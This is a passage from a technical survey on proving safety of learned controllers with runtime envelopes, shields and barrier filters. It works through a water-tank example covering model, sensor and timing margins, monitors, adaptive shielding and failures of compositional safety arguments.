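Damare and colleagues used two existing methods to find barrier certificates. The first, which requires polynomial equations, starts from a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls as the safe controller brings the plant to rest. A region where this quantity stays below some value gives an initial certificate, and an optimiser then enlarges the region step by step. The second trains a small neural network as a candidate for h, using the same loop of training and solver checks that produces neural abstractions. Dynamic programming on a grid can approximate the largest set directly, but Oh and colleagues put its limit at about six continuous variables.

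CESAR produces formulas such as the two for the train. Engineers supply the differential equations, the available commands and the safety condition, and leave blanks for C and for the condition on each command. The ideal C is the set of states from which the controller can win a game against its environment by staying safe forever. Because this game has no last round, CESAR replaces it with a harder one, in which the controller must choose a single command and hold it forever. For the train, that command is "brake". Braking forever is one continuous motion, so there are no repeated rounds to analyse, and ordinary algebra gives the v²/2B condition. Making the game harder can only shrink C, so the result is still safe. CESAR then finds the condition on each command by working out when one period of that command leaves the plant in C.

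A single command is not always enough to keep the plant safe. Another example in *CESAR* is a robot in an L-shaped corridor that can move left or down at constant speed but cannot stop. In the vertical part of the corridor, moving down forever is safe. In the horizontal part, the robot must first go left and then turn down at the corner. *CESAR* therefore lets the controller switch a limited number of times before it settles on its last command. *CESAR* finds that the horizontal part is controllable if the robot travels less than the corridor's width in one control period.

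On eight test problems, CESAR took between 14 and 49 seconds, and a theorem prover confirmed every result. Six of the eight envelopes were the most permissive possible. But the algebra takes a great deal of computation as formulas grow. The tank is again a problem because it eventually overflows or empties whichever command the controller settles on, so CESAR's C would be empty however many switches it allowed.

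*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction with a newer method that works on the full game, including an environment that opposes the controller. The method solved five problems that CESAR could not, taking 21 to 233 seconds on each. In one of them, a vehicle must keep changing direction forever. The method also solved 17 of 25 problems in which a quadcopter must reach a target without hitting obstacles, and ran out of time on the rest. NYCS, a more specialised tool, solved all 25.

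### What conservatism costs

An envelope that replaced every command with the written 6-metre rule would keep the tank safe but make the network pointless. A less cautious envelope can still restrict the network more than safety requires. Under the table from the ten-state model, the valve never opens at 9 metres or above, so the network cannot fill the tank past 9.5 metres, while the exact envelope lets it use the last half metre.

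Simplex can reduce this drawback by using several safe controllers. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, gave a wheeled robot a slow safe controller that could recover from more states and a fast one that could recover from fewer. The monitor let the main controller continue as long as either safe controller could still bring the robot back without letting it stray more than a metre from its path. In simulations with deliberate faults, the monitor took over at an average of 0.44 metres from the path, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when it had only one of the safe controllers. The gain was small, but the monitor's decisions took only 0.03 milliseconds on average. The researchers also tested a neural controller on a real robot, with a longer monitor look-ahead to allow for effects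 missing from the model. In three runs, the monitor intervened about once per run, for about a second at most.

Frequent overrides can be a problem even when the envelope is as permissive as possible. If a network always commands the valve to open, the tank's level climbs past 9.5 metres and the envelope closes the valve. One to three minutes later, the level falls back below the threshold, the valve opens again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Jäger and colleagues note that such chattering wears out equipment.

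Training the network with the envelope in place can help. Oh and colleagues prove that if the envelope is perfect, a controller that performs best with it in place does as well in the long run as the best controller that never breaks the safety rules. For the tank, the exact envelope is perfect in this sense, but the ten-state table is not.

Oh and colleagues tested approximate envelopes on a simulated car with more than 40 observed quantities. One envelope used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe, and it allowed some violations. The second simulated each proposed command followed by the fallback, and permitted the command only if the car ended up in a state known to be safe, such as standing still. This second envelope allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. Controllers trained with either envelope performed at least as well as those trained without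 one.

*FAITH* (2026) found the same benefit with a learned filter. A controller not trained through the filter performed worse because it had not adapted to being overridden, and it was also slightly less safe. Controllers trained through a fixed copy of the filter had measured safety rates of 99.98% in one environment and 100% in another, but these measurements do not prove that the controllers are safe.

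A filter that looks safe with one controller can fail with another if its model is only statistically accurate. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) withdraws an earlier claim of formal safety without reduced performance. The guarantee holds only if the filter never has to relax its constraint and the model's error stays within a set margin. With that margin fixed, it covered between 0.3% and 95% of cases, depending on the trained controller.

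## The full argument, and what it assumes about the model, the sensors and the timing

The conditions on a safety envelope concern the states of the real plant, but engineers prove them on a model, and the running envelope receives only sensor readings and acts after some delay. A proof about the real plant must therefore also account for model error, sensor error and delay. The results it needs come from separate literatures on approximate simulation, composition and runtime monitoring. Nobody appears to have published the full argument for one hybrid plant with a learned controller, but these results can be combined into an argument with five premises.

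### The premises

Let δ be the precision of the model, σ the largest sensor error, and d the longest delay before a command takes effect.

1. Model: the plant accepts every command that the model accepts. If both receive the same commands at the same moments, the model has a run whose output stays within δ of the plant's throughout.
2. Envelope: on the model, the envelope keeps the output at least δ away from every unsafe value, whatever the controller proposes. It does so for any readings within σ + δ of the model's output and any delays up to d.
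3. Sensors: every reading is within σ of the plant's true output.
4. Timing: every command from the envelope takes effect within d of the moment it is due.
5. Channel: commands reach the plant only through the envelope.

The premise about the model combines approximate simulation, from Girard, Julius and Pappas, with the requirement from Reissig and colleagues that the model and the plant receive the same command. If the plant has many parts, engineers can find a precision for each part and use a small-gain theorem to derive δ for the whole plant.

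### From the premises to the plant

To prove the envelope premise for every possible controller, we can replace the network with an arbitrary controller. This controller is a transition system with a single state, and it may propose any command, or none, whenever a command is due. We pair every state of the network, including its current weights, with that single state. The arbitrary controller can propose anything the network proposes, so the pairing is a simulation relation, and we can construct it without inspecting the weights.

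The network exchanges only discrete events with the rest of the loop, taking in readings and putting out commands. By Frehse's result on such systems, the loop with the arbitrary controller therefore includes everything that the loop with the network can do, even if the network is retrained or crashes. Monitors have the same advantage. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), a study of highway driving, points out that a monitor derived from a proved envelope can check a neural controller as a black box.

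Now take any run of the real loop.

- Every command that reached the plant came from the envelope, which either passed on the network's proposal or replaced it.
- By the model premise, the model has a run under the same commands, with an output always within δ of the plant's.
- Each reading was within σ of the plant's output, and so within σ + δ of the model's. Each command took effect within d.
- The envelope premise therefore covers the model's run, and the model's output stayed at least δ away from every unsafe value.
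- The plant's output was within δ of the model's, so the plant was never in an unsafe state.

The argument certifies that, if the premises hold, no unsafe state is reachable when the plant and the envelope run with any controller. It does not certify the network itself, because the same proof covers a network that always proposes "open". It also does not cover hazards the engineers left out of the unsafe set, such as a valve wearing out from constant switching.

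### The tank with margins

Suppose the tank's model follows the average water level and ignores waves. Waves can raise or lower the water at the rim, where the sensor sits, by up to 0.2 metres, so the precision is 0.2. The sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres, and the valve may take up to 0.2 minutes to respond to a command. Without these complications, the envelope could permit "open" up to 9.5 metres, but each one lowers that threshold.

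| Allowance | Size | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| one minute of the fastest inflow | 0.5 m | 9.5 m |
| waves at the rim later on | 0.2 m | 9.3 m |
| inflow while the valve is closing | 0.1 m | 9.2 m |
| sensor error | 0.1 m | 9.1 m |
| waves at the moment of the reading | 0.2 m | 8.9 m |

By the same sums, the lower threshold rises from 2.5 to 3.1 metres.

To check the upper limit, suppose the sensor reads 8.9 metres and the network proposes "open". The model's level is at most 9.2 metres, and a minute later it is at most 9.7. If the envelope then closes the valve, the delay can add another 0.1 metres, bringing the level to at most 9.8. A wave can lift the water at the rim to at most 10 metres.

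The precision appears twice in the table, once because it makes the reading a less accurate guide to the model's level and once because it shrinks the range in which that level has to stay. Both allowances are necessary, since the sensor may read the trough of a wave a minute before a crest arrives. The precision limits only the size of the difference between the water at the rim and the model's level, so the proof has to cover the worst case at both moments. If the water always stood exactly 0.2 metres above the model's level, the two errors would cancel and neither allowance would be needed.

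With these margins, the range where the network can choose freely shrinks from 7 metres to 5.8. If the precision were 1.65 metres, the two thresholds would meet at 6 metres, and the envelope would become the written rule that the network was supposed to improve on. With any worse precision, some readings would have no permitted command.

### The premise that no proof can supply

A simulation relation compares two mathematical descriptions, so it can show that a model with few variables stays close to a more detailed set of equations, but not that those equations describe the actual water, pump and valve. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* explains that a safety proof for a hybrid system covers the physical system only to the extent that the hybrid system models it adequately. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, add that any model deviates from the real world.

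*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) carries a safety proof about a hybrid model down to the program that runs on the robot. It uses three theorem provers and verifies one of them inside another. The robot's safety then depends on whether the behavior of its physical surroundings matches the model, which monitors have to check during operation.

Evidence for δ therefore has to come from measurement. If engineers record the water level at the tank's rim for a year and it never differs from the model's level by more than 0.2 metres, that supports the premise but does not rule out a larger wave next year.

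Two related methods estimate this kind of gap, though between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator. In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, a controller designed from the equations alone let the simulated system leave its permitted range, while one designed with the estimated gap included kept it inside. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) extends the idea to simulators with random noise, where the guarantee holds with high confidence. It treats the simulator as the mathematical model plus a disturbance whose bound depends on the state and the command. The model premise needs such a bound for the physical plant, which neither method provides.

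### Watching for departures from the model

A ModelPlex monitor can test whether the plant is still following the model, even if nobody can prove that the model is right. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove what a fallback can achieve when this test fails. If the controller proposed a bad command, the fallback replaces it before it has any physical effect, and the safety proof still applies. If the plant itself departed from the model, the monitor detects this only after it has happened. In that case, they prove only that the fallback would have kept the model safe if it had acted when the departure began.

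A sudden surge that adds 2 metres of water in a minute could therefore overflow the tank before the monitor reports anything. To guarantee recovery, engineers would need a limit on how far the plant can stray before the monitor reacts, which would be another empirical claim about the plant.

Slow departures from the model are easier to survive than fast ones, but harder to detect. In the tank with margins, a reading may differ from the model's level by 0.3 metres. Two successive readings can therefore show a rise of 1.1 metres (0.5 metres of inflow and 0.3 metres of error in each reading) without contradicting the model. Suppose the valve wears until the level rises by 1 metre a minute. If the water is calm and the sensor accurate, a monitor that compares each reading only with the previous one never raises an alarm. At 8.9 metres the envelope still permits "open". A minute later the level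 is 9.9 metres, and the tank overflows while the valve is closing.

Mitsch and Platzer show that after n such checks, the true value may have drifted from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1), where Δ is the largest sensor error. With an error of 0.1 metres, ten successful checks still allow a drift of 2.2 metres. They prove that this simple monitor is enough if the envelope keeps wider margins, so that every level compatible with the next reading is safe.

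Their other solution is to keep a running range of the values that fit all the readings so far. With the worn valve, the level rises by 2 metres in two minutes, but the model and the reading errors together allow a rise of at most 1.6 metres. If the tank starts at 6 metres, the alarm comes at 8 metres. The monitor still misses some departures from the model. In simulations of a water tank with an imperfect sensor, 6% of the steps it accepted were departures.

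### Keeping several models at once

Once a monitor has rejected the only model, the envelope's proof no longer applies. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, therefore start with several models, each with its own proved envelope. Each observation eliminates the models that conflict with it, and the controller may take only actions that every remaining model's envelope permits.

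Suppose the supplier installed one of two pumps, which raise the tank's level by exactly 0.4 and exactly 1 metre a minute, and nobody recorded which. Ignoring the other margins, the envelope at first permits "open" only up to 9 metres, which is safe for both pumps. If the level rises by 0.4 metres in the first minute, that rules out the faster pump, and the threshold rises to 9.6 metres.

Fulton and Platzer also let the controller favour safe actions whose results would distinguish between the models. They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car, with an unknown factor multiplying its acceleration. Their method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for Justified Speculative Control, which allows unverified commands once the plant has departed from its model.

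The safety theorem requires one of the starting models to be accurate. If the pump actually adds 1.5 metres a minute, opening the valve at 9 metres overflows the tank before any reading contradicts either model. The next reading eliminates both. The published algorithm would then permit every command, because it requires only that every remaining model permit the command, which is trivially true when no models remain. An implementation should raise an alarm when this happens.

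Another problem is that a cautious model can keep the envelope from ever becoming less strict. If the model allows any filling rate up to 1 metre a minute, slow filling never contradicts it, so the model stays in the set.

### Learning a parameter during operation

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, avoid listing separate models by leaving unknown quantities in the proof as symbols. In one of their examples, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the acceleration that the controller requests, and θ and φ are unknown. If B is the strongest braking that the controller can request, the train is certain to brake at a rate of at least

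(lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ).

The proof uses only these bounds, so it remains valid as measurements tighten them. At 20 m/s, a train with a guaranteed braking rate of 0.8 m/s² needs up to 250 metres to stop. If measurements show that the guaranteed rate can be raised to 0.95 m/s², that distance falls to about 211 metres, and the shield lets the train accelerate for longer.

Noisy measurements never give a completely certain bound. If the noise follows a normal distribution, adding 4.75 standard deviations to one measurement gives an upper bound that has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Averaging 100 independent measurements of the same quantity reduces that margin to 0.475 standard deviations.

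Each new bound uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the engineers accept, such as one in a million. When the budget runs out, the shield keeps its existing bounds and stops learning. Feng and colleagues prove that the whole run is safe with probability at least one minus the budget.

This calculation would fail if the controller could choose measurements by their results, for example by measuring the brakes a hundred times and keeping only the most favourable value. The shield therefore hides the measured values from the component that chooses which measurements to use, and it uses each measurement in at most one control cycle.

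The theorem also assumes that the equations have the right form and that the noise follows the stated distribution. If the train's brakes weaken as they heat up, θ is not constant, and a bound derived from cold brakes may be false for hot ones. With adaptive shielding, engineers do not need to know θ and φ in advance, but they still have to justify the equation that contains them.

### When a network does the sensing

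The proof still works if an arbitrary controller replaces the learned one, but it needs a limit on the error of any learned sensor. If a network that reads the tank's level from a camera image may report any number, it could report 6 metres every time. The envelope could then only issue a fixed sequence of commands, whatever the true level, and no such sequence can keep this tank safe indefinitely.

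*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) assumes such a limit, ε, on the perception error. A network finds the positions of obstacles in an image, and a proved envelope uses those positions to check each action. The condition for accelerating is the train's condition from *CESAR* with ε added to the required distance. The train that needed about 230 metres would need about 235 if ε were 5 metres.

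The method avoided every unsafe state in four simulated environments with simple graphics. Its safety theorem assumes that every detected position is within ε of the true one, and that the model of the plant is "correct up to simulation", which is the model premise with perfect precision. Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild, which may be fair for the simple images in their tests. But on a public road, a detector that misses one pedestrian in a hundred thousand images violates the detection assumption despite its excellent average accuracy.

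Zheng and colleagues recommend that engineers write such assumptions, including sensor quality and limits on delay, into an explicit contract between the perception network and the rest of the system. The network should report "unknown" when the assumptions fail, so that the envelope can respond. This helps with failures that the network can detect, such as a covered camera, but not when it gives a wrong output with high confidence.

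### Synergistic Simplex

Another option is to check learned perception with a simpler method that engineers can analyse. Perception Simplex, a design for self-driving cars, has a safety layer that applies a classical algorithm to LiDAR (laser distance) measurements. The algorithm always detects an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Engineers can use this limit to calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned system misses such an obstacle, the safety layer stops the car. But it doesn't take lanes into account, so it may also stop for a car parked in the next lane.

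*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use the lane boundaries that the learned system detects. The safety layer brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest. When the learned planner proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the constraints that the action violates and requests another action before overriding the planner.

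Safety engineers normally forbid a safety layer to use unverified outputs. Bansal and colleagues relax this rule based on how functions depend on each other. The safety layer may use a learned function if neither that function nor the learned obstacle detector depends on the other. It may not use a function that the detector depends on, because a single fault in that function could disable both the detector and the check on it. Bansal and colleagues leave the case of functions that depend on the detector for future work.

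Separate simulations tested the two directions. In both, the learned system failed to see a stationary obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the learned system alone crashed in all ten runs, while both Simplex designs stopped every time. With the obstacle in the next lane, there were no crashes, but Perception Simplex completed the route in only one of ten runs, while the version that used lane boundaries completed it in seven. In a separate simulator, a planner that received the safety layer's constraints completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane.

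The guarantee assumes that the sensors work, the obstacles stand still and the lane boundaries are correct. Bansal and colleagues defend the last assumption by pointing out that a car with wrong lane boundaries is already dangerous, but Synergistic Simplex can increase the danger. If the learned system misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane boundary, Perception Simplex still brakes for the obstacle, whereas Synergistic Simplex may ignore it.

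Their own formulas describe the difference. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault causes a failure directly, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. When both faults are present, the probability of failure is:

- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ without a safety layer

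If all three probabilities were 0.5, the results would be 0.5, 0.625 and 0.75. How much this matters depends on how often both faults occur together. Lane detection and obstacle detection may not depend on each other's outputs, but in these tests both came from one learned driving model with the same cameras and LiDAR, so fog or low sun could affect both at once.

### Missed deadlines

The delay d must cover the time from when a command is due to when it takes effect on the plant, including sensing, computation, transmission and valve movement. The tank's margins allow 0.2 minutes in total. If the envelope's computer misses a command altogether, the valve stays where it is for another minute, which can add half a metre of water. Thresholds of 8.4 and 3.6 metres would allow for one missed command, but not for two in a row.

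Engineers could add a timer that closes the valve whenever no command arrives. This prevents an overflow, but if the computer stays down, the level in a tank falls from 6 metres to below its lower limit in 8 to 20 minutes. A timer works better for a plant that can stop and remain safe, such as a train.

Comparing a reading with two thresholds takes almost no time. An envelope that predicts the plant's future at every step is more likely to run late, so it needs a fallback prepared in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two kinds. Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre. Other designs return to the most recently computed safe trajectory.

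Black-Box Simplex, which stores commands, belongs to the second kind. Mehmood and colleagues suggest time limits for the two controllers and the safety check. They also suggest running the untrusted controllers on separate hardware, so that a crash there cannot stop the decision module.

Slow checks then reduce performance but not safety. In the F-16 simulations, the module chose commands every two seconds, and a laptop could simulate one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If one processor simulated all fifteen aircraft in turn, it could simulate only about seven seconds ahead in those two seconds, although the aircraft needed almost a minute to reach the centre of the circle. Fifteen processors could simulate almost two minutes ahead. If the checks never finished in time, the aircraft would continue with the first stored sequence, in which each one flies in its own circle and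 none of them meet.

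## Where composition fails when the controller's behaviour is unknown

The safety argument replaces the network with an arbitrary controller, so it covers every learned one. Engineers know more about the other parts of a plant than their possible outputs. They may know how strongly a tank reacts to its neighbour, or that a furnace responds within 2 time units, and the composition results use such facts. When the network's behaviour is unknown, no such facts are available for it. Some conclusions then no longer follow, but others still hold because an envelope can enforce what the network does not guarantee.

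### Progress towards a goal

Suppose the tank's level has to reach 8 metres at some point. The envelope without margins permits both commands between 2.5 and 9.5 metres, so a competent network can fill the tank to 8 metres within half an hour. But a proof has to cover every controller that fits what the engineers know. One of these opens the valve below 5 metres and closes it otherwise, so the level never comes near 8 metres.

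Without a transition relation for the network, which records the commands it can issue in each state, any model that rules out a command at some moment may exclude one that the network issues. The only sound abstraction is therefore an arbitrary controller, which can issue any command at any time. Proofs that use this abstraction cannot depend on how well the network controls the plant.

An envelope can also stop a competent controller from reaching its goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies barrier filters around controllers that, left alone, would bring the plant to its goal from any starting state. Suppose a robot's controller always steers straight for the goal, and a round pillar of radius 1 metre is centred 3 metres east of the goal. If the robot starts due east of the pillar, it drives west until it reaches the pillar's edge,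 4 metres from the goal. The controller still commands "west", but the filter substitutes the closest velocity that does not take the robot into the pillar, which is zero. The robot remains safe but stays there forever.

A robot that starts slightly to one side slides round the pillar and arrives, so only runs in exact alignment get stuck in this trap. For plants with two variables and a bounded unsafe region, Mestres and colleagues prove that the number of unwanted resting points is odd, 2l − 1, and that l of them are saddle points like the one behind the pillar. The other l − 1 can be worse, attracting every run that starts nearby. Choosing a different barrier function for the same safe set does not remove them. Mestres and colleagues also give an unsafe region for which an attracting trap exists whatever goal-reaching controller the engineers choose.

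*A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a remedy from earlier work, in which an ensemble of neural networks predicts how long the plant will be stuck and adjusts the filter to shorten that time. This makes deadlock less likely but does not rule it out.

A proof of progress has to come from the envelope. The simplest way to get one is to set a deadline, which turns progress into a safety property. Suppose the level must reach 8 metres within an hour. A state then counts as unsafe if the hour is up and the level has never reached 8 metres, and the envelope treats the remaining time as one more variable. Filling raises the level by at least 0.2 metres a minute, so it takes at most 10 minutes from 6 metres. Another minute with the valve closed could lower the level to 5.5 metres, and filling from there takes up to 12.5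 minutes. At 6 metres, the envelope therefore permits "close" only while at least 13.5 minutes remain. The tank reaches 8 metres on time whatever the network proposes.

This proof needs the minimum rate of 0.2 metres a minute, which the ten-state model leaves out. In that model, the level may stay in the same band forever with the valve open.

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) explains why goals with no deadline, such as "visit the charging station again and again", are harder to enforce than safety. No finite run violates such a goal, so there is no moment when the shield must step in. There is also no most permissive rule, because a shield that always permits one more delay permits an endless delay.

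Anand and colleagues' shield works on a known graph of the robot's possible moves. It converts the goal into local conditions. For example, a robot that keeps returning to a certain junction must keep taking the turn towards the charger. The learned policy assigns a probability to each action, and the shield shifts probability towards the turns that the robot has neglected. An enforcement parameter sets the size of the shift, and operators can raise this parameter when the battery runs low. Anand and colleagues prove that the expected reward can stay as close as desired to the unshielded optimum, provided the robot can get from any state where the goal is achievable to any other such state.

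The shield treats the policy as a black box, but it depends on the structure of the graph. A graph that only simulates the plant may contain moves that the plant cannot make, and a shield that relies on such a move may wait for it forever. Anand and colleagues call for abstractions that over-approximate the plant for safety and under-approximate it for progress, but leave them to future work. A bisimilar model would do both. The second direction of bisimulation, which requires the plant to match every move in the model, therefore matters again here, even though safety does not need it.

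### Commands that vary too steeply

If the controller is part of a feedback loop, Girard's small-gain condition limits how steeply its commands may vary with the state.

Take the plant dx/dt = −2x + u, where x is now the distance above or below some reference level, and let the controller set u = k(x). Compare two runs x and x′, with difference e = x − x′. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

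de/dt = −2e + k(x) − k(x′).

Suppose k has the Lipschitz constant L, so that |k(x) − k(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′|. Then

d|e|/dt ≤ −2|e| + L|e| = −(2 − L)|e|,

and the runs converge if L is below 2. In the terms of the small-gain condition, the plant has decay rate 2 and input weight 1, the controller multiplies a difference by up to L, and the ratio L/2 has to be below 1.

The limit is the same if the controller updates its command only at intervals. Over a period of length h with a constant command, the difference is multiplied by at most

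e^(−2h) + (L/2)(1 − e^(−2h)),

which is below 1 exactly when L is below 2.

Above that limit, knowing the Lipschitz constant L is not enough to tell whether the runs converge. The controllers k(x) = 3x and k(x) = −3x both have L = 3, but with the first the difference between runs follows de/dt = e and grows exponentially, while with the second it shrinks exponentially at rate 5.

Many learned policies have no Lipschitz constant. A network that scores "open" and "close" and issues the command with the higher score switches abruptly where the scores cross. Suppose k(x) is 1 when x ≥ 0 and −1 when x < 0. A run that starts at 0.01 approaches 0.5, and a run that starts at −0.01 approaches −0.5. The gap between them grows from 0.02 to almost 1, as it would from any smaller gap across zero. A simulated run may therefore differ greatly from a run of the real plant that starts in almost the same state.

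Safety can still hold in these cases. Suppose a clamp keeps the input u between −1 and 1. At x = 0.5, dx/dt = −1 + u, which is at most zero, and at x = −0.5, dx/dt = 1 + u, which is at least zero. A run that starts within 0.5 of the reference level therefore stays within 0.5 of it under every controller, including steep, random and constantly changing ones. Two such runs can end up one unit apart while both remain safe.

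When no bound on the controller's steepness is known, a clamp can bound its range instead, and engineers can enforce that bound without knowing anything about the network. Range bounds also suit composition, because each part can guarantee to stay in some set as long as its neighbours stay in theirs. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) builds safety proofs from such contracts. But it warns that they do not immediately imply the whole system is safe, because the reasoning may be circular, and it cites a counterexample in which the equations have no Lipschitz constant.

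### Guarantees that depend on each other

Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024), in *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties*, give a similar counterexample for hybrid systems. In its continuous part, x starts at zero and changes at a rate equal to the cube root of the input w. If the input is always zero, x is always zero, so the system satisfies the contract "zero in, zero out". When the output x is fed back as the input, one solution stays at zero, but x = (2t/3)^(3/2) also satisfies the equation and reaches 1 after 1.5 time units. The usual argument relies on there being a first moment when something goes wrong. This solution has no such moment, because at every moment after the start, the assumption and the guarantee have both already failed.

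Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud therefore require a stronger contract. The guarantee must hold at the start without any assumption, and it must outlast the assumption, either through the next jump or for some further time. They prove that feedback is then sound if the guaranteed set contains its boundary.

Loosening the output limit in an ordinary contract can sometimes turn it into a strong contract. Suppose a part guarantees outputs of at most 6, and its output never jumps by more than 0.5. It then satisfies the strong contract for any limit above 6.5. If its neighbour tolerates inputs up to 6.6, the feedback loop is safe, and the output never exceeds 6.

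A safety envelope easily meets the stronger requirement. It chooses each command from a reading it already has and holds that command until the next one is due, so the guarantee on its commands still holds for a time after the assumption on its readings fails. A network without an envelope can issue any command on its list at any time, so the only contract it satisfies is that its commands come from that list.

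Even if a separate envelope enforces each part's safety, that is still not enough when the envelopes use the same equipment. Suppose tanks A and B each overflow at 10 metres. A receives a steady inflow that nobody can stop. A valve lets water run from A to B, and a pump can empty B. The levels change by the following number of metres each minute.

| Valve | Pump | Tank A | Tank B |
|---|---|---|---|
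| open | off | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| open | on | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| shut | off | +0.3 | 0 |
| shut | on | +0.3 | −0.4 |

A's envelope opens the valve whenever the level in A is above 9.7 metres, and B's envelope shuts it whenever the level in B is above 9.4 metres. Each envelope is sound on its own, provided the valve moves as that envelope requires. Neither envelope needs to control the pump, so both leave it to the network.

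If the network never runs the pump, the combined level of the two tanks rises by 0.3 metres a minute whatever the valve does. Starting from 5 metres each, both tanks are nearly full after about half an hour. If A is then at 9.9 metres and B at 9.7, A's fallback opens the valve, which raises B to 10.3 metres, while B's fallback shuts it, which raises A to 10.2. Opening the valve and running the pump would have kept both tanks safe, but neither envelope includes that command. If both tanks reach 9.9 metres, the pump is too slow to keep them both safe.

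One repair is to order the envelopes. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) numbers the agents and lets each rely only on guarantees from lower-numbered agents, which avoids circular reasoning. For the two tanks, A can come first. The valve then always follows A's envelope, so that envelope needs no guarantee from B. After a minute of draining, A is at 9.7 metres or below, so A's envelope never forces the valve open for two minutes in a row.

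B's envelope can rely on this. Above 9.4 metres, it runs the pump and shuts the valve unless A's envelope has forced it open. In the worst case, B starts a minute at 9.4 metres with the valve open and the pump off, and reaches 10.0. The valve then shuts and the level falls to 9.6. A may force the valve open for the next minute, which raises B to 9.8, and then the level falls back to 9.4. Neither tank overflows, provided the plant does not start with A above 9.7 metres and B above 9.8.

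The opposite order does not work. If B comes first, its original envelope may hold the valve shut permanently while the pump stays off, and then no envelope can keep A safe.

Sometimes no order works because each part's guarantee depends on the other's, as with the tank and the lookup-table controller that had entries only from 5 to 7 metres. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, allow such circular dependencies by checking all the guarantees together. They give each agent an obligation, such as "never leave this post before the goal is reached", and require that the obligations together imply safety. An algorithm then takes a finite model that also tracks whether each obligation still holds, and keeps only the states where every agent has at least one permitted action and every combination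 of permitted actions leads to another kept state. If the initial state is kept, each agent can choose independently among its permitted actions, and the agents' shields enforce all the obligations at once.

This also makes the shields less restrictive. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. If each agent's shield has to allow for anything the other might do, both agents are limited to 0. If the second agent is obliged always to choose 0, the first can safely choose 1. In one of the tests, a runner has to pass through doors that two other agents hold open by standing on plates. A shield that must allow for a holder walking away keeps the runner out of the doorways. With contracts, the holders' shields keep them on the plates, so the runner can cross. For three of the six test environments, Adalat and colleagues found that no set of independent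 shields could enforce the chosen safety requirement.

The method assumes an exact finite model, which the paper suggests obtaining by bisimulation, but few hybrid plants have one. For safety alone, a feedback refinement relation should be enough, since it includes every outcome of every command, although the paper does not prove this. Each agent must also be able to determine its permitted actions from what it observes. In the two-tank plant, for instance, B's permitted actions depend on whether A's envelope has forced the valve open, so B must be able to detect this.

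Designing the envelopes of barrier filters jointly means showing that some command satisfies all the inequalities at once. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) reports that early work merged several barrier functions into one without settling whether such a command exists, and that later proofs covered special cases, such as linear systems and wheeled robots avoiding round obstacles.

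Mousavi, Tan and Ames (2026), in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls*, check only the corners of a region and extend the result to every state between them. This requires constraints of a suitable mathematical form. In one version, a command that works at every corner also works everywhere in the region. In another, each corner has its own command, and a state in between gets a mixture of them. Mixing works for a motor or a steering wheel, but not for a valve that can only be open or shut.

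### Blocking and hidden channels

An envelope that waits for the network's proposal before acting can stall if the network stops. To avoid this, the envelope can read the latest proposal from a memory cell when a command is due, and use its fallback if the cell is empty. This meets the non-blocking condition on the envelope's side, because the network can't delay the next command by sending no proposals or too many.

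Equipment can also reject commands. Anand and colleagues' shields can adapt when an action becomes temporarily or permanently unavailable, as long as the robot can still meet its goal with the remaining actions.

Hidden channels are harder to handle because they violate a premise of the proof without producing a command that the envelope could reject. Suppose the network and the envelope share a processor, and a burst of computation by the network lengthens the envelope's delay from 0.2 to 0.5 minutes. The tank's margins allow for only 0.1 metres of inflow while the valve closes, but inflow now adds 0.25 metres. If a wave comes at the wrong moment, the water can reach 10.15 metres even though the envelope permits every command the network sent.

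A shared battery creates a similar problem. If heavy computation drains the battery enough to weaken a train's brakes by 10%, the train's stopping distance at 20 metres a second rises from 200 to about 222 metres. Frehse's composition result, which the safety argument used, covers only parts that share no variables, and the battery's charge is a shared variable.

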